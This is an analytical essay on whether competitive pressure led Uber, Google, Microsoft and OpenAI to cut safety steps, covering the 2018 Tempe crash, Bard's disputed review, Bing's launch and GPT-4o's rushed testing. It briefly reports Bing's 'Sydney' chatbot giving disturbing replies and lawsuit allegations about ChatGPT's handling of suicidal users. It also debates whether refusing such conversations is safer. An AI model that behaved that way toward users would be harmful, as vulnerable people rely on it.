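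Travis Kalanick was just as blunt in private. In 2016 Uber paid $680 million for Otto, a start-up founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had just left Google's self-driving project. Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken trade secrets with him. In December 2017, after repeated complaints from Waymo, Uber handed over scores of pages of text messages between Kalanick and Levandowski (Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017)).

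At the trial in February 2018, Waymo's lawyer presented a text message in which Levandowski called the contest a race and wrote that "second place is first loser". Kalanick had agreed, according to *Ex-Uber CEO grilled about old texts in high-tech heist case* (2018). CBS News quoted another text in which Levandowski wanted to "take all the shortcuts we can find". Verdict reported that Kalanick's emails included the phrases "war time" and "losing is not an option". Levine and Somerville reported for Reuters that Kalanick considered self-driving cars essential to Uber's survival and resented trailing Waymo.

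Kalanick clearly saw a threat and said so well before the crash. But Waymo's lawyers chose these messages to suggest theft, and the "shortcuts" may have had nothing to do with safety.

### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph. Its only occupant was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

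| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
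| 1.5 | The system detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its operators regularly encountered pedestrians who did.

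The braking worked as Uber had designed it. When the system detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop and the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

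The Board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a failure to address automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture at ATG. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

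### Which safeguards Uber had dropped

Uber's clearest cut corner was removing the second operator. It had required two people in each car, but merged their jobs in September and October 2017. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists the second person's duties as noting abnormal driving, calling out road signs and helping navigate. Uber argued that one person could handle the note-taking with a new tablet. The NTSB accepted that the tablet helped, but concluded that Uber had removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road, and the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

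ATG also neglected checks that its own policies called for. It banned operators from using phones and recorded the operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. ATG's policy required drug tests for new operators, but nobody hired after May 2017 took one. The NTSB did not think drugs had impaired Vasquez, but it considered the missing tests a sign of ATG's poor commitment to safety.

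Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking is a less clear case. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash, so Uber could probably have had this protection earlier by making it a priority.

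ATG had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. This was one of Uber's most basic failures, though by the company's own standards it was not cutting a corner.

### Did competition cause the changes?

Kalanick lost his job in June 2017 (ABS-CBN, *Uber vs Google*), before ATG made the most important changes, such as removing the second operator that autumn. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, considered closing the self-driving programme, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. He therefore probably did not share Kalanick's belief that Uber could not survive without it. Kalanick's fear may explain why Uber had such a large programme, but it does not directly explain the decisions of late 2017.

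None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions a competitor or a deadline. The best evidence in its report that Uber gave up safety for speed is that Uber said it removed the second operator to run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* adds that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log. But Uber might have wanted more miles even without a rival, because developers generally believed at the time that more driving made a system better.

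Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, offered another explanation in a separate statement. He thought ATG had itself become complacent and had decided it didn't need a dedicated observer because everything was going so well. His explanation is hard to reconcile with what ATG knew about its cars. Internal documents obtained by the New York Times showed the cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a human intervening, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018).

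The most detailed evidence about motives comes from a Business Insider investigation in November 2018, based on internal documents and accounts from seven current and former employees. The employees said ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the programme because it was far behind its competitors. The leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a public demonstration at the end of the year. ATG also aimed to offer driverless rides to the public by then, according to The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday's fatal crash*.

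In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve but not to brake hard.

Some employees thought the aim was to give Khosrowshahi a smooth ride, and the timing fits. But the engineers wrote in their email that a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber similarly told investigators that it wanted to avoid erratic driving (Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*). Both motives may have been real, since a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is dangerous as well as uncomfortable.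 Uber's decision to rely entirely on the operator in an emergency is harder to defend, because only weeks earlier it had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

The Business Insider account suggests that ATG's leaders were mainly afraid of their chief executive. Waymo mattered indirectly, because its lead made ATG look like a waste of money. Personal gain may have mattered too. ATG's directors earned around $1 million a year, and some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said only a few people did and that it had since ended these bonuses. One engineer instead blamed poor communication between teams. The witnesses were anonymous, spoke after a death and mostly disliked how the unit was run. The emails from November 2017 are stronger evidence, but they show what ATG changed more clearly than why it made the changes.

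A few days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, emailed its leaders to warn them about frequent accidents (Sherman, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, 2018). He also complained that operators were badly trained and asked for the second operator in each car to be brought back (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). The warning came too late to show whether the leaders would have ignored it to meet their deadlines.

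The first two of the four questions asked about each company therefore have clear answers for Uber. Kalanick saw a threat, and ATG dropped safeguards. The link between them is plausible but indirect, and it looks more like temptation than fear in the race models' sense. No one quoted in the emails or the trial seems to have expected Waymo to neglect safety, and ATG stood to gain from cutting its safeguards even if Waymo kept all of its own.

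### Waymo's slower course

Waymo was far ahead of Uber. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, reported that a human had to take over from Uber's cars every 0.8 miles in March 2017. Waymo (2019) reported one takeover per 5,595 miles in California in 2017, and about half that rate in 2018. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the companies tested in different places and may have counted takeovers differently. The NTSB also mentions the criticism that a developer can reduce its count by making its system less ready to hand over control, which may be more dangerous. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

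Waymo launched a taxi service in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2018 but was slow to remove the human driver. Its cars had driven 6.1 million autonomous miles there by September 2020, but only 65,000 of them, about 1%, with no one behind the wheel (VentureBeat). The cars had been in 18 accidents.

Waymo's caution doesn't show that fear made Uber careless, because Waymo had started years earlier, had a rich parent company and had no ride-hailing business to lose. Comparing Uber before and after its fatal crash is more useful. In September 2018 ATG's senior leaders heard that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to Business Insider, so they were still under pressure. But when ATG resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in every car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 mph. Pennsylvania, where it was now testing, asked for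 a second person only on roads with higher speed limits. Uber was able to adopt these safeguards despite competition, although the death had given it much stronger reasons to do so.

Uber had more time in 2016 than Kalanick thought, though Waymo may yet take much of its business. Waymo launched its service first, and Uber survived. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and Uber later began offering Waymo rides through its own app. Kalanick had assumed that the winner's rides would be far cheaper or better, but a robotaxi that still has an employee at the wheel saves little money.

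Rushing does not seem to have helped Uber either. Removing the second operator at most doubled its test mileage for about five months. The crash then stopped its road testing for nine months, while Waymo and General Motors continued theirs. When Uber resumed, it tested only on a one-mile loop near ATG's headquarters. Uber lost more testing because of the crash than it had gained by removing the second operator, though a second operator might not have seen Herzberg in time.

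## Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon wondered whether they would still need a search engine. Search advertising brought in more than half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Unlike the rival taxi service that Uber had feared, ChatGPT already existed, and anyone could try it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then built the same technology into its own search engine, Bing, which was much smaller than Google's.

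Google and Microsoft had similar technology and competed for the same searches in the same months, but Google was defending a business that Microsoft was attacking. Comparing them therefore helps show whether fear of disruption made Google cut safety corners.

### Google's reasons for waiting

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT was released. In August 2022 it let members of the public try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios rather than open conversation. About a week after ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google was losing its advantage to less cautious start-ups. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean defended the caution. They argued that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, a risk that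 small start-ups don't face. Dean also worried about bias and toxicity, and said that some competitors' models "make stuff up" when they are unsure.

Other senior people gave similar reasons. James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke that month of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, later said that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the chatbot was ready to be a product (ITPro, *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*).

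These reasons include concern for both the public and the brand. A company that holds back a chatbot to protect its reputation will release it once waiting looks more damaging. Google's advertising business may also have given it a reason to wait, as sales of existing products did for the disk-drive makers.

Google's safety reviews were also weaker than its public caution suggested. The most detailed account of the period, a Bloomberg investigation that Insurance Journal also published as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It describes an ethics group that had never recovered from losing its two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google pushed out in 2020 and 2021. Google promised in 2021 to double the group's size, but two employees said that ethics reviews of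 products were still almost entirely voluntary, except in Google's cloud business and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. One former employee who had tried to work on fairness said managers complained that it got in the way of "real work".

Google therefore had no rigorous review system for ChatGPT to destroy. Its one strong restraint was that it kept its best models from the public and even from many of its own engineers, some of whom had to try out ideas on other companies' models first.

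### From code red to Bard

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", its term for an emergency that takes priority over other work. Li, citing a New York Times story, reported in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* that Pichai moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of Google's products) and other departments to help develop and release AI products. The reassignments were to last until a conference in May. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company, attended several strategy meetings. The plans included 20 new AI products, according to The Decoder's *Google plans chatbot search engine and 20 new AI products*.

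Moving Trust and Safety staff may or may not have reduced safety work, since an abuse specialist who joins a chatbot team could make the chatbot safer or could spend the time helping to ship it. Google was still considering harm. Li mentions a memo on the difficulty of releasing AI without hurting users or society, and an idea to limit prototypes to 500,000 users.

Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting that December of the responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold the company's published AI principles. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release, and Gennai told the group that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Products would still need to score 100% for child safety, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent" instead of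 99%. Employees also told Bloomberg, according to the Insurance Journal reprint, that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal Google presentation that described further changes. Google had created a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", to push the staff who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve projects more quickly. The company also planned to find ways for the teams that built AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology.

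OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. As a competitor, he had an interest in making Google look careless, but his reading of the word is hard to dispute. A faster review can be just as thorough if a company hires more reviewers, but Google also planned to accept more risk and to let developers check their own work.

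The presentation is the best evidence that Google changed its safety steps because of the threat. Google wrote it within about two months of ChatGPT's release, so hindsight could not have shaped it. But it describes general plans, not what happened to any one product.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, calling it an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune (2023)). Microsoft unveiled the new Bing the next day. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told Wired that Google had given it 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT and had asked for "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz. Bard's first advertisement included a wrong answer, which Hsiao called an innocent mistake. ITPro noted that the press had expected a release in May, though nobody outside Google knew whether it had brought the announcement forward. Even if it had not, Google set the 100-day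 limit in response to a rival's product, which closely ties Bard's schedule to the threat.

### The disputed review of Bard

About 80,000 people helped Google test Bard, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises a Wired article. Many of the results were bad. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February 2023, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong.

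Google's handling of the formal assessment of these risks is disputed. Bloomberg reported that members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation in March saying Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. These leaders then "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

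Wired reported, according to Android Authority, that Google's review of Bard was shorter than usual and ineffective. The responsible innovation team would normally have taken months to test such a system, but Google pressed it to finish sooner. Reviewers worked evenings and weekends and still could not keep up with Bard's new models and features. Google overruled those who wanted to delay the launch. Google responded that "no teams that had a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching.

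These statements could all be true. Google's denial covers only teams with power over launches, and the company may have regarded Gennai's reviewers as advisers. That would be hard to reconcile with Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, which describes reviewers as deciding whether to pursue a project. However, that document is a general summary, and the reviewers it describes may include senior leaders.

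Gennai says she passed on the risks and added some of her own, but she does not say whether she passed on her team's judgment that Bard was not ready. If she did, the leaders knowingly rejected their reviewers' advice. If she did not, they may have approved the launch without knowing that the reviewers opposed it. Either way, the decision moved up to senior managers, as threat-rigidity theory predicts, and some of them were responsible for products.

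A former high-level Google employee later gave Fox Business a harsher account (*Former Google employee*), saying that the reviewers had called Bard unsafe and that Gennai edited their responses before sending them on. Gennai argued that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not usually go through all the review steps. The former employee dismissed this, and said that some colleagues who found early results worrying asked to examine Bard's data and were told that Google had to get to market "because we are losing to ChatGPT". Google replied that the claims were old, reflected one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launched AI products.

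If that remark is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that fear of a rival made Google refuse a particular check. But it comes from one anonymous critic recalling it long afterwards. The account agrees with Bloomberg's on the main events, though the two may not be independent, because the same person may have been a source for both.

The former employee also described causes that had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Google promoted people for launching products, so managers had a personal reason to hurry past reviewers even without a competitor. Google assigned reviews through an online form, nicknamed CHAOS, that set no deadlines unless a launch was near. Some reviews went to people who did not understand the technology. A company loses less by overruling reviews like these, although Bard's reviewers had noticed real faults.

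It is unclear how much harm Bard's launch did. Some employees thought that Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. The later release of an image generator under Bard's new name, Gemini, went worse. Staff had asked for more time and urged Google to block pictures of people. Google released the generator in February 2024, and it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because Google had overcorrected for earlier stereotypes. Google then stopped it from generating pictures of people until August, so the company would have lost little by giving the testers more time.

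### What Microsoft wanted from Bing

When Microsoft unveiled the new Bing, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters that "the race starts today". Platformer noticed an exultant tone in the executives' remarks. In an interview that day (Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*), Nadella called changes in technology like this one a great opportunity. He called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" in search, and said he hoped it would respond and wanted people to know "that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023).

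Microsoft had little to lose in search. O'Brien (2023) noted in *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’* that Bing trailed far behind Google. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

Nadella's words on stage are weak evidence that Microsoft felt no fear, because an executive will talk about opportunity in public even if he is privately worried. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was more candid in a 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates. He admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of the AI work at OpenAI and Google's subsidiary DeepMind. He began to take it seriously when they built language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate", according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft had therefore worried about falling behind in AI, but not about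 losing its main business, which was the threat Google faced three years later.

Microsoft's hurry also began before ChatGPT. In October 2022 it reorganised its ethics and society team, which helped designers build the company's AI principles into its products. The reorganisation cut the team to about seven people, from a peak of about 30 in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording, obtained by the newsletter, in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high". He gave this as the reason for moving most of them elsewhere. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressures had not changed. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team on 6 March 2023.

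The recording is stronger evidence of a link between haste and lost safety work than anything public about Bard, because the manager who made the cut explained it at the time. But he said the pressure came from his own superiors, and he did not mention a threat from Google or anyone else. It is also unclear how much safety work Microsoft lost. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules, and said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying them. Montgomery argued that the work was moving into the product teams. Staff there may know a product better, but they are also more likely to work to its deadlines.

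In one of its last projects, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists almost perfectly. It suggested blocking requests that named these artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

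### Sydney and the test in India

Microsoft had reason to be careful with chatbots. In 2016 it released one called Tay, which learned from people on Twitter and expressed sympathy for Hitler within a day. The new Bing was available only to testers and people on a waiting list, but users encountered disturbing behavior within days. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) found that the chatbot had already disturbed people months earlier, under the name Sydney. Microsoft therefore had warnings before its launch event, though a few user complaints may never have reached the people who planned it.

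In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before it was evaluated by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly used to approve releases (Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026)). She also said that the model posed no great risk.

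Campbell testified under oath, which gives her account more weight than an anonymous interview. But Musk's lawyers called her to support their case that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and she had left after OpenAI dissolved her team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her remark that the risk was small makes her account more credible, since it did not help the side that called her.

The low risk doesn't excuse the test, because the board existed to find out how risky a model was before people used it, and Microsoft could not have known the board's answer in advance. By the companies' own standards, Microsoft cut a corner. This is a clearer example than Bard, because Google's reviewers finished an evaluation before senior managers decided to launch anyway, while Microsoft gave people in India the model before the board had evaluated it. Campbell worked for OpenAI, however, so her testimony is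 better evidence of what Microsoft did than of why.

### The defender and the attacker

The best evidence that competition changed Google's behaviour comes from comparing what it did before and after ChatGPT. The company had shown LaMDA only in controlled demonstrations, and its executives defended that policy a week after ChatGPT's release. Less than four months later, it opened Bard to the public over its reviewers' objections. This looks like fear in the sense used in race models, because Google waited while others did and hurried once a less cautious company had released a chatbot.

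Besides frightening Google, ChatGPT showed that millions of people would enjoy a chatbot that made mistakes, which weakened the argument about Google's reputation. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model of early release, a rival's launch can be the best available test of a firm's own system. Google may have learned that a flawed chatbot was less dangerous to its brand than it had thought. Some employees had long believed that public feedback would improve the technology faster, and a former product manager, Gaurav Nemade, told Bloomberg that he saw positive changes coming from the code red. New information from ChatGPT's launch could explain why Google released a chatbot at all, but it explains less well why Google gave the team 100 days or shortened the review.

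Microsoft's conduct looks more like temptation than fear. It pressed for speed before ChatGPT had alarmed anyone, and Nadella wanted Google to join the race. A company that cut its reviews only because it feared a rival's recklessness would be unlikely to encourage that rival to hurry. Microsoft may still have worried that another company would use the technology first, so fear may have played some part.

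Both companies seem to have overestimated how quickly chatbots would change search. Bing reached 100 million daily users by March 2023, a third of them new since the relaunch, and Samsung reportedly considered replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its phones. But later that year Nadella described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google kept its lead in search, and by 2025 its models ranked alongside OpenAI's. Either company could probably have spent a few more weeks on review without losing its place in the market.

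Fear of disruption may have been enough to make Google overrule its reviewers, although its weak review system and its habit of rewarding launches made this easier. Companies probably don't need that fear to cut safety corners, since Microsoft bypassed a safety board while pursuing a business it had never dominated. Nobody has measured how much safety work each company lost, so comparing them can't show how much fear added at Google. The comparison does suggest that Microsoft would have had reason to hurry even if Google had promised to take its time, because a slower Google would have left more of the search market for Microsoft to win, and each percentage point of that market was worth $2 billion.

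## OpenAI under pressure, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had no market to defend when it released ChatGPT and alarmed Google. By 2024 it had the world's most popular chatbot, and its rivals were catching up. Challenges came from Google in May 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and Google again in November 2025. Some of these threatened OpenAI much more than others, so its responses can be compared. If fear of rivals makes it cut safety steps, the worst cuts should come when the threat is greatest.

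The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI itself was changing. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* that the company grew from fewer than 800 employees to nearly 1,800 in less than a year, and that many of the new employees worked in commercial roles. Nearly half of its safety researchers resigned within six months.

### The week before GPT-4o

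In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping people make bioweapons. That October it announced a "preparedness" team to look for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI said it would not release a model that was rated "high" or "critical" on any of the risks it measured. A new Safety Advisory Group would read the ratings and advise the company's leaders. OpenAI's first big chance to apply this system came with GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound.

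OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet it. OpenAI invited its staff to a launch party before the testing began. The testers then fitted the tests into a single week, although employees complained. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

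Fortune's sources gave a similar account. According to Kahn and colleagues, the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change. The sources said OpenAI had chosen the date largely because of Google. It knew about the conference and wanted to draw attention away from it and stop people from concluding that Google was pulling ahead.

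Murati had responded to earlier requests of the same kind by delaying, but she gave a different answer when a rival's event was approaching. This is good evidence that the event affected her decision, but it depends on anonymous sources.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It said it had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that one of these features was voice, which many users had expected immediately. OpenAI also told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

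A member of the preparedness team gave the Washington Post a more detailed defence. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said a week was enough to complete the work but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that his team did not want to do it again.

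The tests were more than a formality because, under the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed what OpenAI released, though not when. But the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which had to decide what the results meant, that it would have little time to study them, so both the testing and the review were rushed.

Neither newspaper account gives the length of testing OpenAI had originally planned, so a week of testing doesn't prove that it cut corners. Whether the testers finished matters more, and one of Fortune's sources said they had not entirely completed or verified the tests by the launch, although their preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. A safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do things. That could have raised its rating from "medium" to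 "high", and OpenAI had said it would not release a "high" model. OpenAI replied that the later tests were flawed and that "medium" was correct.

OpenAI may well be right about the rating, and many employees had expected the model to pass. But if the tests were unfinished, the company released GPT-4o before completing a step it had treated as necessary. A few more weeks might also have settled the dispute about persuasion before the release.

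The threat, however, was small. No one in either account suggests that Google's conference could have destroyed OpenAI. If OpenAI had waited another week, it would have lost some publicity and perhaps a little of its reputation as the leader. The sources also don't say that OpenAI expected Google to neglect its own tests. OpenAI stood to gain from launching first however careful Google was, so its motive was closer to temptation than to fear in the race models' sense.

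OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but Fortune's sources described another rush four months later. After OpenAI trained o1, a reasoning model, Altman pushed to release it almost immediately, overruling many of Murati's teams, who thought it was not ready. The team that makes a model's answers more helpful and safer was still working on o1 weeks after its release in September 2024, although this work normally comes before release. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

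This time there was no rival event to beat. One source said Altman was mainly eager to show investors that OpenAI's models were still better than its competitors', while the company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion. Competition mattered because it affected what investors would pay. A company that needs outside money to keep operating may therefore feel pressure to release a model even when no rival is launching anything.

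### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he killed himself. In October they amended the suit to allege intentional misconduct instead of recklessness (Ostrovsky 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* goes beyond the press reports about GPT-4o, alleging that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024 until Altman learned the date of Google's event, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

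Evidence for these claims would tie the lost testing time to Google much more firmly. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and this one gives no source for either claim. Fortune's source had named Murati, not Altman, as the person who refused more time, though both may have done so. Other details in the complaint come from the press. It repeats the Washington Post's quotation about the launch party and attributes to "reports" the claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into a week. It also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. The complaint therefore does not independently confirm what the newspapers reported.

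The rushed tests described in The Washington Post's story also don't explain Adam Raine's death. They were for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, and doing them more slowly would not have shown how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager. For evidence about self-harm testing, the complaint cites a system card that OpenAI published in August 2025 for a later model, GPT-5. On that card, GPT-4o has a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions.

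Their inference is plausible. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. But asking only single questions is a flaw in the test's design, and another month of testing with the same questions would have produced the same perfect score. Haste may have kept OpenAI's staff from devising a better test, but the score alone cannot show this.

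The complaint's other main charge is that OpenAI rewrote a safety rule. Its 2022 guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to let users who raised mental health problems feel heard and point them to support, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. Ostrovsky notes that both versions still instructed ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm.

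These changes are easy to verify in OpenAI's own documents, but it is harder to tell whether they made ChatGPT less safe. The complaint treats the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the rule's wording is narrower. A chatbot that refuses to talk may also leave a desperate person without help. The family's lawyers say OpenAI's real purpose was to keep people using ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI would have had that incentive even without rivals, because longer conversations can make users more attached to a product.

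Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed complaints on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the October complaints, which accuse OpenAI of, among other things, rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they should count as one set of allegations.

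California's courts are handling many of the private suits together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. That day KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible. Their allegations remain unproven, but the cases could force OpenAI to produce the emails and schedules that would show who chose GPT-4o's release date and why.

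### What witnesses said under oath

Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reveals little about GPT-4o. Murati testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a New Yorker report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, so this happened before the rush to launch GPT-4o.

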